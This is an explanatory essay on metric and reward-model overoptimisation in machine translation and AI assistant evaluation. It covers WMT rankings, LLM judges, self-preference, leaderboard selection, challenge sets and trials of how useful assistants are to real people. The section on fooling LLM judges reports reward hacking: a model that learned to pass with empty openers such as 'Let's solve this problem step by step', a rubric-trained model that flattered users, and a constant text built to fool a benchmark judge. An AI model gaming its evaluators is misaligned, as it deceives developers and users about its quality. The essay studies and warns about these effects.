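Suppose a metric's score is a translation's true quality plus a random error, and each varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. Across ordinary translations, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71. If someone picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates, its score will be about 4.6 points above average, but its quality will be only about 2.3 points above average, so the metric shows twice the real gain.

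Rare flaws in a score do more damage. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 also has a feature that earns it 10 undeserved points. The correlation only falls to 0.69, so a meta-evaluation would hardly reveal the flaw. A set of five candidates will include one with this feature 0.5% of the time. A set of 1,000 will include at least one 63% of the time, and such a candidate will then nearly always be picked as the best.

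### Picking one of five candidates

A translation system normally uses a procedure called beam search to find roughly the translation to which it assigns the highest probability. The most probable translation isn't always the best. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) give the example of a German report that an outbreak had come "mit Ansage". Beam search produced "with announcement", while two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue", both of which the system rated far less probable.

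Developers can instead generate many candidates and let a metric choose. In **quality-estimation reranking**, a metric that needs no reference scores each candidate against the source, and the system outputs the one with the highest score. **Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding** uses a metric that does need a reference:

1. The system generates N candidates, y₁ to y_N.
2. The metric u scores each candidate h against every candidate, as if each were a reference.
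3. The system outputs the candidate with the highest average score, (1/N) × Σ u(h, yⱼ).

The idea is that a translation close to most of the plausible ones is a safe choice. The table applies both methods to "Der Arzt hat ihr von der Reise abgeraten." For MBR, the metric counts the words two candidates share. Each candidate's comparison with itself is left out, since it would add the same amount to all five scores. The reranking scores are invented.

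| Candidate | Correct? | Average words shared with the others | Reranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The doctor advised her against the trip | Yes | 4.75 | 0.84 |
| 2. The doctor advised her on the trip | No | 5.25 | 0.81 |
| 3. The doctor advised her on her trip | No | 4.75 | 0.74 |
| 4. The doctor counselled her on the trip | No | 4.75 | 0.88 |
| 5. The doctor told her not to travel | Yes | 3.00 | 0.79 |

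MBR outputs candidate 2, and reranking outputs candidate 4, perhaps because "counselled" sounds medical. Both translations are wrong. A better metric would score candidates 1 and 5 as equivalent in meaning, but MBR would still choose a wrong translation because three of the five candidates share the misreading. Reranking could choose candidate 1 if its metric handled "abgeraten" correctly, but nothing prevents it from choosing a single candidate that the metric badly overrates.

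### What experts thought of the chosen translations

Freitag and colleagues tried both methods on English–German news, with 1,000 candidates per sentence. Professional translators rated the results with MQM, where a lower penalty is better. BLEURT is a neural metric trained on earlier human ratings.

| Translation | BLEURT score | Experts' penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 75.6 | 0.39 |
| Beam search | 71.6 | 2.03 |
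| MBR with BLEURT | 79.0 | 1.66 |

MBR with BLEURT improved the translations. Major errors from terms that didn't fit the context fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions from 18 to 7. But BLEURT also scored the chosen translations above the human one, while the experts gave them more than four times the penalty they gave the human translation. Other metrics were less useful as targets. The experts penalized translations chosen with chrF (2.14) and YiSi (2.45) more than those from beam search.

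Reranking with the two reference-free metrics that had done best in WMT's latest tests produced worse translations than beam search or MBR. On a scale from 0 to 6, professional translators gave the reranked translations 4.05 and 3.44, compared with 4.47 for beam search and 4.67 for MBR. Some of the translations that the metrics ranked highest had nothing to do with the source text. Such a translation scores poorly under MBR because it resembles none of the other candidates.

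MBR also failed when the candidates came from a model a quarter of the size. BLEURT still rose slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5, but the human rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55.

These systems are old, and current language models rarely produce a translation unrelated to its source, but the methods are still in use. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, the model generates candidate translations one after another with a prompt to refine them, and LLM judges vote on pairs of candidates in a round-robin tournament. On WMT25 data, the team found that this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately.

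José Pombal and colleagues introduced the term **metric interference** in *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) for using the same metric, or related ones, both to build a system and to evaluate it. They studied two common uses of a metric in building systems, filtering training data and choosing outputs. In both cases, scores for single translations became distorted even on metrics that nobody had optimised directly, which undermines the popular precaution of tuning on one metric and reporting another. Many neural metrics are trained on the same human ratings and start from similar language models, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The paper also proposes a correction that uses several metrics. On WMT24 data, it ranked systems more accurately than the organisers' own combination of metrics for most language pairs.

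### The two rankings at WMT25

WMT25's automatic ranking averaged five scores. Two came from LLM judges using the GEMBA prompt, two from the neural metrics MetricX and XCOMET, and one from CometKiwi, a neural metric that needs no reference translation. The organisers had warned that such metrics are biased towards systems tuned to them, and they included the LLM judges partly to reduce this bias. However, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* notes that some teams had used GEMBA itself as a training reward.

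The table shows some of the largest shifts, plus two systems that used metrics and rose. Each place is a system's rank among the machine systems that people rated for that language pair.

| System | Place by metrics | Place by people | How it used metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT, English–Japanese | 1 | 7 | Training rewards |
| In2x, English–Japanese | 2 | 12 | MBR |
| Kaze-MT, Japanese–Chinese | 4 | 9 | Reranking of 512 candidates |
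| Laniqo, English–Italian | 10 | 18 (last) | MBR and reranking |
| Algharb, English–Chinese | 4 | 1 | MBR and reranking |
| GemTrans, English–Italian | 5 | Joint 1 | Training rewards |
| Mistral Medium, English–Japanese | 10 | 3 | None known |
| Claude 4, English–Chinese | 12 | 3 | None known |

The organisers simply prompted Mistral Medium and Claude 4 for translations, though the models' makers may have used metrics in training. The exact rankings are uncertain. For Japanese, different raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.28. Counting the human translation, In2x could plausibly rank anywhere from ninth to sixteenth, still far below second.

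The pattern fits the warning, but the rises of Algharb and GemTrans show that a system can use metrics and still do well. Shy-hunyuan-MT's training rewards included XCOMET and GEMBA scores, which Kocmi and colleagues suggest may explain why it topped the automatic ranking in all but one language pair. That ranking overrated it, but human raters still placed this fairly small model second among the machines in both Czech and Russian. The same thing had happened a year earlier. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Unbabel-Tower70B led the automatic ranking in every language pair but not the human ranking, probably because both its MBR decoding and the automatic ranking relied on COMET.

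Cohere's Command A and CommandA-WMT allow a cleaner comparison. CommandA-WMT is a version of Command A that Cohere trained further for the competition, and it chose among up to 20 candidates by MBR with MetricX. People rated both systems in eight language pairs. CommandA-WMT did better in the automatic ranking in all eight, but its human scores were higher in only six, including Maasai, where both systems' translations were unusable. The human score rose from 76.4 to 82.6 for English to Czech but fell from 86.8 to 85.6 for Czech to German, even though the system rose to second place in the automatic ranking for that pair.

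In Egyptian Arabic, where many systems used the wrong variety, the human score fell from 74.0 to 34.6. Metrics such as CometKiwi don't take the intended language or dialect as an input, so tuning a system on them doesn't reward it for keeping the dialect.

The choice of metric can also shape a system's style. Google's team trained GemTrans with several metrics as rewards and found that different mixtures made it more literal or more creative. The team submitted the more creative version, expecting people to prefer natural text even if it was somewhat less accurate. In a separate analysis of Serbian translations, an annotator marked both errors and exceptionally idiomatic passages. GemTrans had more idiomatic text than the human translation (5.7% of words against 4.2%) but also more errors (9.6% against 7.8%).

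Training a translation system on a metric can produce improvements that human evaluators confirm. A paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025) describes Direct Quality Optimization, which trains a system on a quality metric instead of human preferences. The paper reports improvements in every language of a multilingual model and checks them with human evaluation.

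### The curve of overoptimisation

Developers of assistants face the same problem with reward models. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, then optimised an assistant against a proxy and checked its answers with the large model.

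The proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When the assistant picked the best of n answers, the large model's score followed the formula

R = d × (α − β × d)

Here R is the gain over the untrained assistant, and d measures how far the answers have moved from what it would normally write (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The number α reflects how useful the proxy is at the start, and β how quickly its mistakes take over. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the curve looks like this:

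| d | Answers to choose from (n) | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |

Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with the logarithm of d in place of the second d. Larger proxies and more training data delayed the decline. The usual penalty for moving too far from the original assistant had about the same effect as stopping training sooner and didn't raise the true score at a given distance.

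The result doesn't show where the peak would be if people rated the answers, because the experiment treated the large reward model's scores as the truth, including its mistakes. A developer also can't tell from the proxy's score that the peak has passed, and would have to collect new human ratings during training to see the true curve.

### Fooling LLM judges and rubrics

An LLM judge can be exploited even though it can read instructions and give reasons. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues built a program that answers every question with the same text. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compared answers with those of a baseline model, the program won 86.5% of comparisons after an adjustment for length. The researchers designed the text to confuse the judge, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would find such text.

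A model can find simpler tricks by itself during training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yulai Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was being trained on questions with reference answers. It began to reply with little more than an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the judge accepted many of these replies as correct. Sometimes a colon was enough. Several leading models of the time made the same mistake when used as judges. The researchers reduced these errors by training a judge on examples of empty replies.

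Training on rubrics has the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Zenan Huang and colleagues trained a model on a large collection of rubrics, and it learned to open by complimenting the user's question and to praise its own answer for meeting the requirements. The team added a rubric that penalised these habits, but this only works for habits that someone has noticed. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), by Junkai Zhang and colleagues, argues that overoptimisation depends mainly on whether the reward scores excellent answers above very good ones. Average agreement with people is a poor measure of this, because most pairs of answers in a typical test are easier to tell apart.

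### Judges that favour their own answers

A model may score its own answers too highly even without training against the judge. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng studied this **self-preference** in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the models' self-preference increased. Dawei Li and colleagues found in *Preference Leakage* (2025) that a judge also favours models trained on text it wrote, much as neural metrics favour systems tuned on a related metric.

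A model's high rating of its own output isn't proof of bias. In the English–Czech results at WMT25, GPT-4.1 as a judge ranked its own translations second, while human raters ranked them sixth among the machine translations. But Command A, made by another company, ranked GPT-4.1 first. Both judges probably rewarded something in its translations that the human raters didn't value.

In the recent paper *Hy-MT3*, Tencent uses its own judge, TransRubric, as the main measure of its translation models and also intends it to guide their development. TransRubric averages the verdicts of two models, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That same model, when using step-by-step reasoning, scores highest on TransRubric of all the models compared, with 94.1 against 92.1 for the runner-up. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it comes fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, although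 the top four are within 0.6 points. The difference may arise because the DeepSeek judge favours its own translations, but GPT-OSS-120B could also be biased towards OpenAI's models. Among the models tested without step-by-step reasoning, Tencent's largest model comes first with both judges, which is more convincing than either result alone.

### Choosing which model to enter

Selective publication can distort a ranking even when people do the judging. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that some companies tested many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and published only the result they wanted. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before Llama 4 was released. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together had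 received less than a third. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, which implies that the model would win 53% of votes against an equally good one. New votes after release gradually correct this error, but they don't remove the advantage gained by picking the version whose style voters like best.

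The site's operators disputed much of the paper. They said that any company could test several versions, that finding the one people prefer was a legitimate use of the site, and that the paper undercounted open models. They also objected to its most striking number, a relative gain of up to 112% from training on Arena data, because it came from a separate test scored by an LLM judge rather than by Arena's voters. That objection is fair, but it doesn't address the complaint about unpublished results. If a company can withhold its lower scores, readers need to know how many versions it tested.

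A tuned version of a model can rank far above the released one. In April 2025, Meta advertised second place on the site for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick optimised for conversation. The downloadable version later entered at 32nd. The site's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

### A metric from another family

The most convenient protection is to use a metric that developers haven't optimised their systems for. In the English–Czech results, the LLM judge held up much better than the neural metrics.

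| System | CometKiwi | XCOMET | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | 0.574 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.639 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.628 | 0.565 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Laniqo | 0.643 | 0.608 | 69.9 | 66.1 |

Both neural metrics score Laniqo above Gemini, although human raters scored it more than 22 points lower. GPT-4.1 ranks all four systems in the same order as the human raters. *Hy-MT3* reports that at WMT26 even the simple chrF ranked systems more accurately than the newer xCOMET and CometKiwi, with a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.890, against 0.822 for xCOMET and 0.724 for CometKiwi. Interference would explain this result, but unfamiliar languages might too.

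A new metric gives protection only until developers start optimising it, and teams are already training on LLM judges and using them to choose outputs. For assistants, comparing scores with those of a second reward model can reveal an odd weakness in the first, such as scoring answers higher because they contain colons. If both models were trained on votes from the same kind of people, the comparison can't reveal a weakness that those voters share.

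### People as the final judges

WMT lets human ratings override the metrics, but until 2025 this applied only to systems that the automatic ranking admitted to the human evaluation. Any system left out kept its automatic rank as its official result, so an overrated system could take a better one's place in the human evaluation. The plan to have people rate nearly every system at WMT26 mostly fixed this problem.

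This works because WMT's raters judge translations from systems that nobody trained to please them. Developers of assistants, however, train them to give answers that people prefer. If new raters resemble the people who supplied the training preferences, a higher win rate shows that training succeeded in pleasing such people, but the assistant may also have learned to exploit their mistakes. A human check can still be independent if the raters differ from those people in a way that matters, for instance if they are specialists with time to look things up. This independence is more important because assistants may learn to persuade raters.

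### Challenge sets

A **challenge set** is a collection of test cases designed to expose a particular weakness. Separate research teams build these sets for WMT, some for metrics and some for translation systems. Lavie and colleagues report that, on the 2025 sets for metrics, automatic judges could still give high scores to fluent text unrelated to the source. Other sets revealed gender bias and unstable scores for very poor translations. Such cases are rare in ordinary output, but a system trained to raise its score may learn to produce them. WMT26 again asked participants to run their evaluation systems on challenge sets.

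A challenge set can mislead if its scoring is flawed. One WMT25 set for translation systems, RoCS-MT, tests informal Reddit posts full of misspellings and stretched words such as "mooooorreeee". CometKiwi, the metric used to score it, sometimes rewarded systems for copying the stretched word instead of translating it. From English to Russian, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on this set and Laniqo third, while Gemini, the raters' favourite on the main test, came thirteenth. Gemini may be weak on informal text, but metric interference is at least as likely an explanation. On a set of 465 hand-written linguistic test items for the same language pair, Gemini tied for first.

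Challenge sets remain useful when human preference is the target, because their authors can settle the right answer before any rater sees a reply. For example, a horticulturalist could collect descriptions of tomato plants for which a laboratory has confirmed the cause of yellowing, including some descriptions that don't contain enough information for a diagnosis. A reply that confidently recommended a fertiliser plan would fail on the incomplete descriptions, no matter how many people liked it. The developer would have to keep the cases out of training and replace them regularly, and the set would test only for mistakes its author had thought of.

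## Judging helpfulness

An assistant can pass a challenge set and still be of little use, because a correct answer may not be the one the person needs. To measure usefulness, evaluators have to decide what "helpful" means. People use the word in at least three senses, and most evaluations of assistants capture only two.

### One tax question

Someone in the United States writes to an assistant: "I worked from home all last year in a 150-square-foot room. How much can I deduct on my federal tax return? Just give me a number, no hedging." A self-employed person who uses the room regularly and only for work can deduct $5 per square foot under a simplified method, which makes $750. Most employees can't deduct anything. The user hasn't mentioned which they are. Here are three possible answers:

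- "You can deduct $750."
- "$750 if you're self-employed and use the room only for work, $0 if you're an employee."
- "It depends on your circumstances. Please consult a tax professional."

In the narrowest sense, an answer is helpful if it **follows the request**. The user asked for one number without hedging, and only the first answer gives one. Helpfulness can also mean **pleasing the user**. The first answer probably does best here too, since it is definite and the news is good. A third sense is **leaving the user better able to do what they set out to do**, which here is to file a correct tax return. In this sense, "$750" is worse than no answer for an employee, because it leads to a false deduction. The answer with two numbers works for both kinds of user and takes a few seconds longer to read. The referral to a professional neither follows the request nor pleases the user, and it does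 little to help them file correctly.

This last sense is closest to the working definition of helpfulness given at the start. Under it, the assistant still isn't entitled to replace the user's goal with a worthier one. If the user had mentioned being self-employed and using the room for nothing else, "$750" would be the best answer in all three senses.

A rater can check from the text alone whether an answer follows the request, and users can report at once whether it pleased them. But someone has to look at what users did next to find out whether the answer left them better off. Evaluators rarely check this, although following requests no longer separates strong models well. In the WMT25 instruction task run by Kocmi and colleagues, the ten best models all averaged between 6.02 and 6.25 out of 7 for following the request.

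LLM judges can also miss what is wrong with the $750 answer. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) tested judges on wrong answers to vague financial questions. A judge called Sol accepted 4 of 70 such answers when it was not given the underlying data and 28 of 70 when it was. One possible reason is that an answer's figures can match the data even when it answers a different question from the one the user meant. The researchers found this pattern only after the fact, and it came from six questions, so the test needs repeating.

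### Measuring how people use translations

Translation researchers have occasionally measured directly how useful translations are. *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016) describes work from 1998 in which White and Taylor tried to rank tasks, such as sorting documents or identifying their topic, by how bad a translation could be and still be good enough for the task.

In the classic method, readers answer comprehension questions about a foreign text using only a machine translation, and evaluators compare their marks with those of readers who had a professional translation. Forcada, Scarton and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Gap Filling as a Cheaper Alternative to Reading Comprehension Questionnaires*, tested 30 people this way on English versions of 36 German documents. They also tried a cheaper test, in which 60 people filled gaps in professionally translated sentences,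 using machine translations as hints.

| Translation | BLEU | Comprehension score (0 to 1) | Gaps filled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | – | 0.81 | – |
| Google | 0.31 | 0.75 | 59% |
| Bing | 0.28 | 0.71 | 62% |
| Systran | 0.20 | 0.68 | 57% |
| In-house system | 0.24 | 0.59 | 55% |
| None | – | – | 19 to 26% |

Machine translation was clearly useful, since readers filled two to three times as many gaps with it as without. BLEU ranked Systran last, but readers scored higher with it than with the in-house system, though that difference could be due to chance. The only significant difference in comprehension between two machine systems was Google's lead over the in-house system. Even readers with the professional translation lost almost a fifth of the marks, so some mistakes came from the readers rather than the translations.

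A machine translation is useful to a professional translator if it takes little time to correct. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) found that starting from a machine's draft cut translation time by 63%, with similar final quality. It is harder to show that a slightly better draft saves more time. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues had 15 professionals correct Czech drafts of 99 English passages. The drafts came from 13 systems, and some documents came with a human translation or no translation instead.

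Editing human drafts took 3.2 seconds per word, and translating from scratch took 6.0. Editing machine drafts took from 4.1 to 8.3 seconds per word, with no clear relation to the systems' BLEU scores. Drafts from the system with the lowest score took 5.1 seconds per word to edit, while those from one of the highest-scoring systems took 6.5. An older study of weaker systems had found that each additional BLEU point saved 0.16 seconds per word.

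Timing data are very noisy. The software once recorded 1,482 seconds for a single word, presumably because the translator was doing something else, and the researchers had to cap thinking time at ten seconds per word. Only one person edited each version of a document, so a slow editor could make a good system look bad. Faster editing also doesn't always mean a better final text. Editing drafts from a system that translated whole documents at once took 8.0 seconds per word, yet reviewers found the least serious errors in the edited texts.

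Coffee breaks can inflate editing time but not the number of edits, though people also differ in how much they change. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) measured edits relative to the length of the text. People from the translation profession averaged 8 on this measure, and language technology experts scored more than 10 points higher. According to *Improving CAT Tools in the Translation Workflow* (2019), more edits don't necessarily take more time.

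### When users can't check the translation

Most users of machine translation, unlike post-editors, can't read both languages. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) studied 65 physicians who spoke no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from real emergency discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether they would give each translation to a patient. They did this first without help, then again with one of two aids. For 30 of them, the aid was an automatic label estimating the translation's quality. For the other 35, it was a **backtranslation**, Google's translation of the Chinese back into English.

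The researchers weighted each decision by the physician's confidence, rated from 1 to 5. A correct decision added the confidence divided by 5 to the score, and a wrong one subtracted the same amount. On a scale where 100 would mean always right and fully confident, the quality labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6, while backtranslation hardly changed it (7.9 to 8.6). The physicians also had more confidence in the quality labels (2.6 out of 5) than in backtranslation (1.6).

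But backtranslation worked better on the most dangerous errors. Bilingual physicians had judged one mistranslated sentence about seizure medication to be life-threatening. With backtranslation, 97% of physicians withheld it, compared with 80% of those with quality labels. For a sentence giving the doses of two antibiotics, the figures were 94% and 53%. This doesn't show in the average score, which counts withholding a harmless sentence and handing over a dangerous one as equally bad. Backtranslation may have worked partly by making physicians more suspicious of every translation, since those who used it were also worse at recognising good ones. Even so, a hospital that chose the tool its doctors liked better would have let through more of the dangerous errors.

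Users' opinions were also a poor guide in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested 452 visitors to a museum in Washington. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps by choosing which of two pictures matched her message. One message meant she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which pointed to a decorated floor. The translation had "write" instead of "stepped on", which pointed to a wall of sticky notes.

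Visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading, but they were no less confident. Those who spoke Spanish well weren't misled. All visitors learned after each choice whether it was right, and at the end rated how willing they would be to use the translator again. Those who had seen misleading translations gave it 2.90 out of 5, and those who had seen clumsy but harmless ones gave it 2.81, which was not a significant difference. So even after learning which choices were wrong, people penalised awkward English about as much as misleading errors.

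### Why ratings became more common

WMT relies on ratings, which may seem odd if the point of a translation is to be useful. Forcada and colleagues call evaluation of usefulness for readers "surprisingly uncommon" and give cost as one reason. Someone has to write questions for every document and mark the answers, and a control group needs a professional translation. Many texts, such as news and novels, also have no obvious task that readers could be tested on.

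These tests are also bad at separating systems. Even with 432 gap-filling problems per system, most differences between systems could have been due to chance. The researchers suspect that readers make do with whatever translation they get. Failing to separate systems is a serious drawback in a competition, but it may be the most useful finding for a company choosing a translation system, because a cheaper system that readers understand equally well is good enough.

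Ratings are also easier to reuse, since the time it takes to edit a translation depends on the editor, the software and the job. So researchers had good reasons to rank systems by ratings rather than editing time, but those reasons don't show that the highest-rated system helps people most.

### Trials of assistants

The clearest test of whether ratings and benchmarks predict how well a model helps people in practice comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios written as if they were the patient, chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would,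 mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

| Stage | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 95% |
| Model's messages to a participant | 66 to 73% |
| Participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the participants who had models. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing what to do, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

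The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Models also responded inconsistently. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Participants were poor at picking out the right suggestions. About 34% of the conditions that models mentioned were correct, compared with 39% of those that participants listed.

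Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for human participants, did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the corresponding scenario right. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and its results for individual scenarios were unrelated to people's. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25, who had less reason to be thorough than someone in pain, but the control group had the same incentives.

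Expertise doesn't always solve the problem. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well on its own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions. In some cases the model's answers or citations were wrong, which the invitation didn't mention. The model made physicians more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when they shouldn't have. A satisfaction survey would be unlikely to detect this, because someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

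Some large trials still measure mostly impressions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 users of Google's health app. People who used a specialised assistant to prepare for a doctor's appointment felt better prepared than those who used a plain chatbot, and clinicians rated the assistant's conversations more comprehensive. Participants answered the survey straight after the chat, so it can't show whether the appointment went better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) followed students who used a well-being app over a semester and reports preliminary evidence of benefits, including for mindfulness. That trial also relied on self-reports, but these are hard to avoid when measuring well-being, and the trial ran long enough for the novelty to wear off.

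An AI assistant can improve students' work while they use it but leave them doing worse without it. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with maths practice. Students with a plain GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that allowed no AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm. Whether the plain chatbot is helpful therefore depends on whether a student only wants to finish the homework or wants to learn maths.

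People can also misjudge whether an assistant saved them time. In a 2025 trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. In 2026 METR reported that newer tools probably speed programmers up, but that the effect was hard to measure because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

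### When raters disagree

Translation researchers mostly treat disagreement between raters as noise. They correct for how strict each rater is, average the scores and see low agreement as a fault in the protocol. That makes sense if each translation has a correct score that the raters are all estimating. Users of AI assistants have more reason to disagree. An accountant and a first-time filer could ask a tax question in identical words, but the accountant would want the relevant rule and the filer would want an explanation in plain English.

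A reward model that has no information about who is asking can't represent this difference. Suppose 60% of the people who ask are first-time filers, who always prefer the plain answer, and 40% are accountants, who always prefer the technical one. The reward model will score the plain answer higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points. It would learn the same gap if everyone were nearly indifferent and picked the plain answer 60% of the time. An assistant that always gave the plain answer would bother hardly any of these indifferent users, but it would give the accountants an answer they never wanted.

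The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the information that such a reward model lacks. It links 8,011 conversations with 21 models to 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, who described themselves and what they wanted from an assistant. The ranking of the models depended partly on which participants the researchers included. But the participants chose their own topics, so two groups might have preferred different models because they asked about different things.

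*Diverging Preferences* (2024), by Michael Zhang and colleagues, looked at why annotators disagreed about the same pairs of answers. Most disagreements came from vague requests or different tastes in style, not from annotators' mistakes. This may also help explain why LLM judges agree so little with visitors to Chatbot Arena, since the judge has to guess why the visitor asked. Kreutzer and colleagues measured an average Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.20 to 0.28 for four judges, where 0 is chance agreement.

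Asking the same people twice is a simple way to separate noise from real differences between them. If they mostly repeat their own choices but differ from each other, the differences are stable. In the cESA experiment on translation, when raters saw one translation at a time, their ratings differed from each other's about twice as much as from their own when they rated again. So translation raters have stable differences too, though some of these may be in how strict they are rather than in what they value.

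The same assistant can also affect people differently. In a trial with small-business owners in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues found that advice from GPT-4 had no effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained from it, while those who had been struggling did worse.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes three ways for a model to serve people who differ. It can present the range of reasonable answers, adapt to a particular user, or reproduce the spread of views in a population. The tax answer with two numbers is a small example of presenting the range. But some disagreements come from mistakes rather than different needs, and those shouldn't be preserved. For example, raters who think that an employee can deduct $750 are wrong about the law.

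### Length and style

Some features of an answer attract votes whatever the user's purpose, and length is the best documented. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) reported that rewarding models only for length during training reproduced most of the measured gains from ordinary preference training.

The usual remedy is a statistical adjustment. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Yann Dubois and colleagues assumed that a judge's choice depends on how good the two models are, how hard the question is and how much longer one answer is than the other. They estimated the effect of each and calculated what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. For example, a win rate of 62% corresponds to a lead of 0.49 on the scale that reward models use. If length accounts for 0.30 of that, the adjusted lead is 0.19, which corresponds to a win rate of 55%.

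The team tested this by comparing GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers with those it gave when told to be concise or verbose. The concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons, and the verbose ones won 64.3%. After the adjustment, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. Chatbot Arena has since offered a similar adjustment that also covers headings, lists and bold text.

Such adjustments can remove too much. The tax answer with two numbers is longer than "You can deduct $750", and the extra words make it useful. The calculation treats those words the same as padding because it uses only the number of words and the judge's choice.

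An experiment that changes the style and keeps the content fixed avoids this problem. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), 285 American adults rated advice that sounded like an AI, an expert or a member of an online forum but kept the same facts, numbers and recommendation. Any systematic difference in their ratings of the three versions therefore has to come from how the advice is presented. However, participants reported whether they would rely on the advice, not what they did with it.

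### Does helpfulness need a common standard?

Sceptics could argue that translation protocols can't measure helpfulness, because protocols like MQM only work if all raters apply the same standard. In translation, the source text supplies that standard. On this view, a request to an assistant gives raters no shared standard, because people who type the same words want different things.

Everyone who rates a particular answer needs to use the same standard for marking errors, since otherwise one rater may mark as an error what another considers a sensible choice. The standard can change from one question to the next, as it does in the HealthBench rubrics.

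The source text supplies only part of the standard for judging a translation, because it determines what the translation should mean but not what people will use it for. Forcada and colleagues give the example of an otherwise perfect translation from Russian that lacks every "a" and "the". It would be fine for getting the gist but would need a lot of work before publication. An MQM rater who marks each missing article as an error has assumed a purpose, probably without noticing, because the other raters assume the same one.

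Requests to assistants do leave the purpose open, but an evaluator can state it. In the Oxford trial, three doctors agreed on the right course of action for each scenario because the scenario specified who the patient was and what they had to decide. The tax question becomes just as definite once raters know that the user is an employee who wants to file a correct federal return. The sceptics' conclusion therefore holds only for requests whose purpose nobody has stated. Evaluators could test this reply by showing some raters only the request and others both the request and its purpose. If the reply is right, the raters who know the purpose should agree more often.

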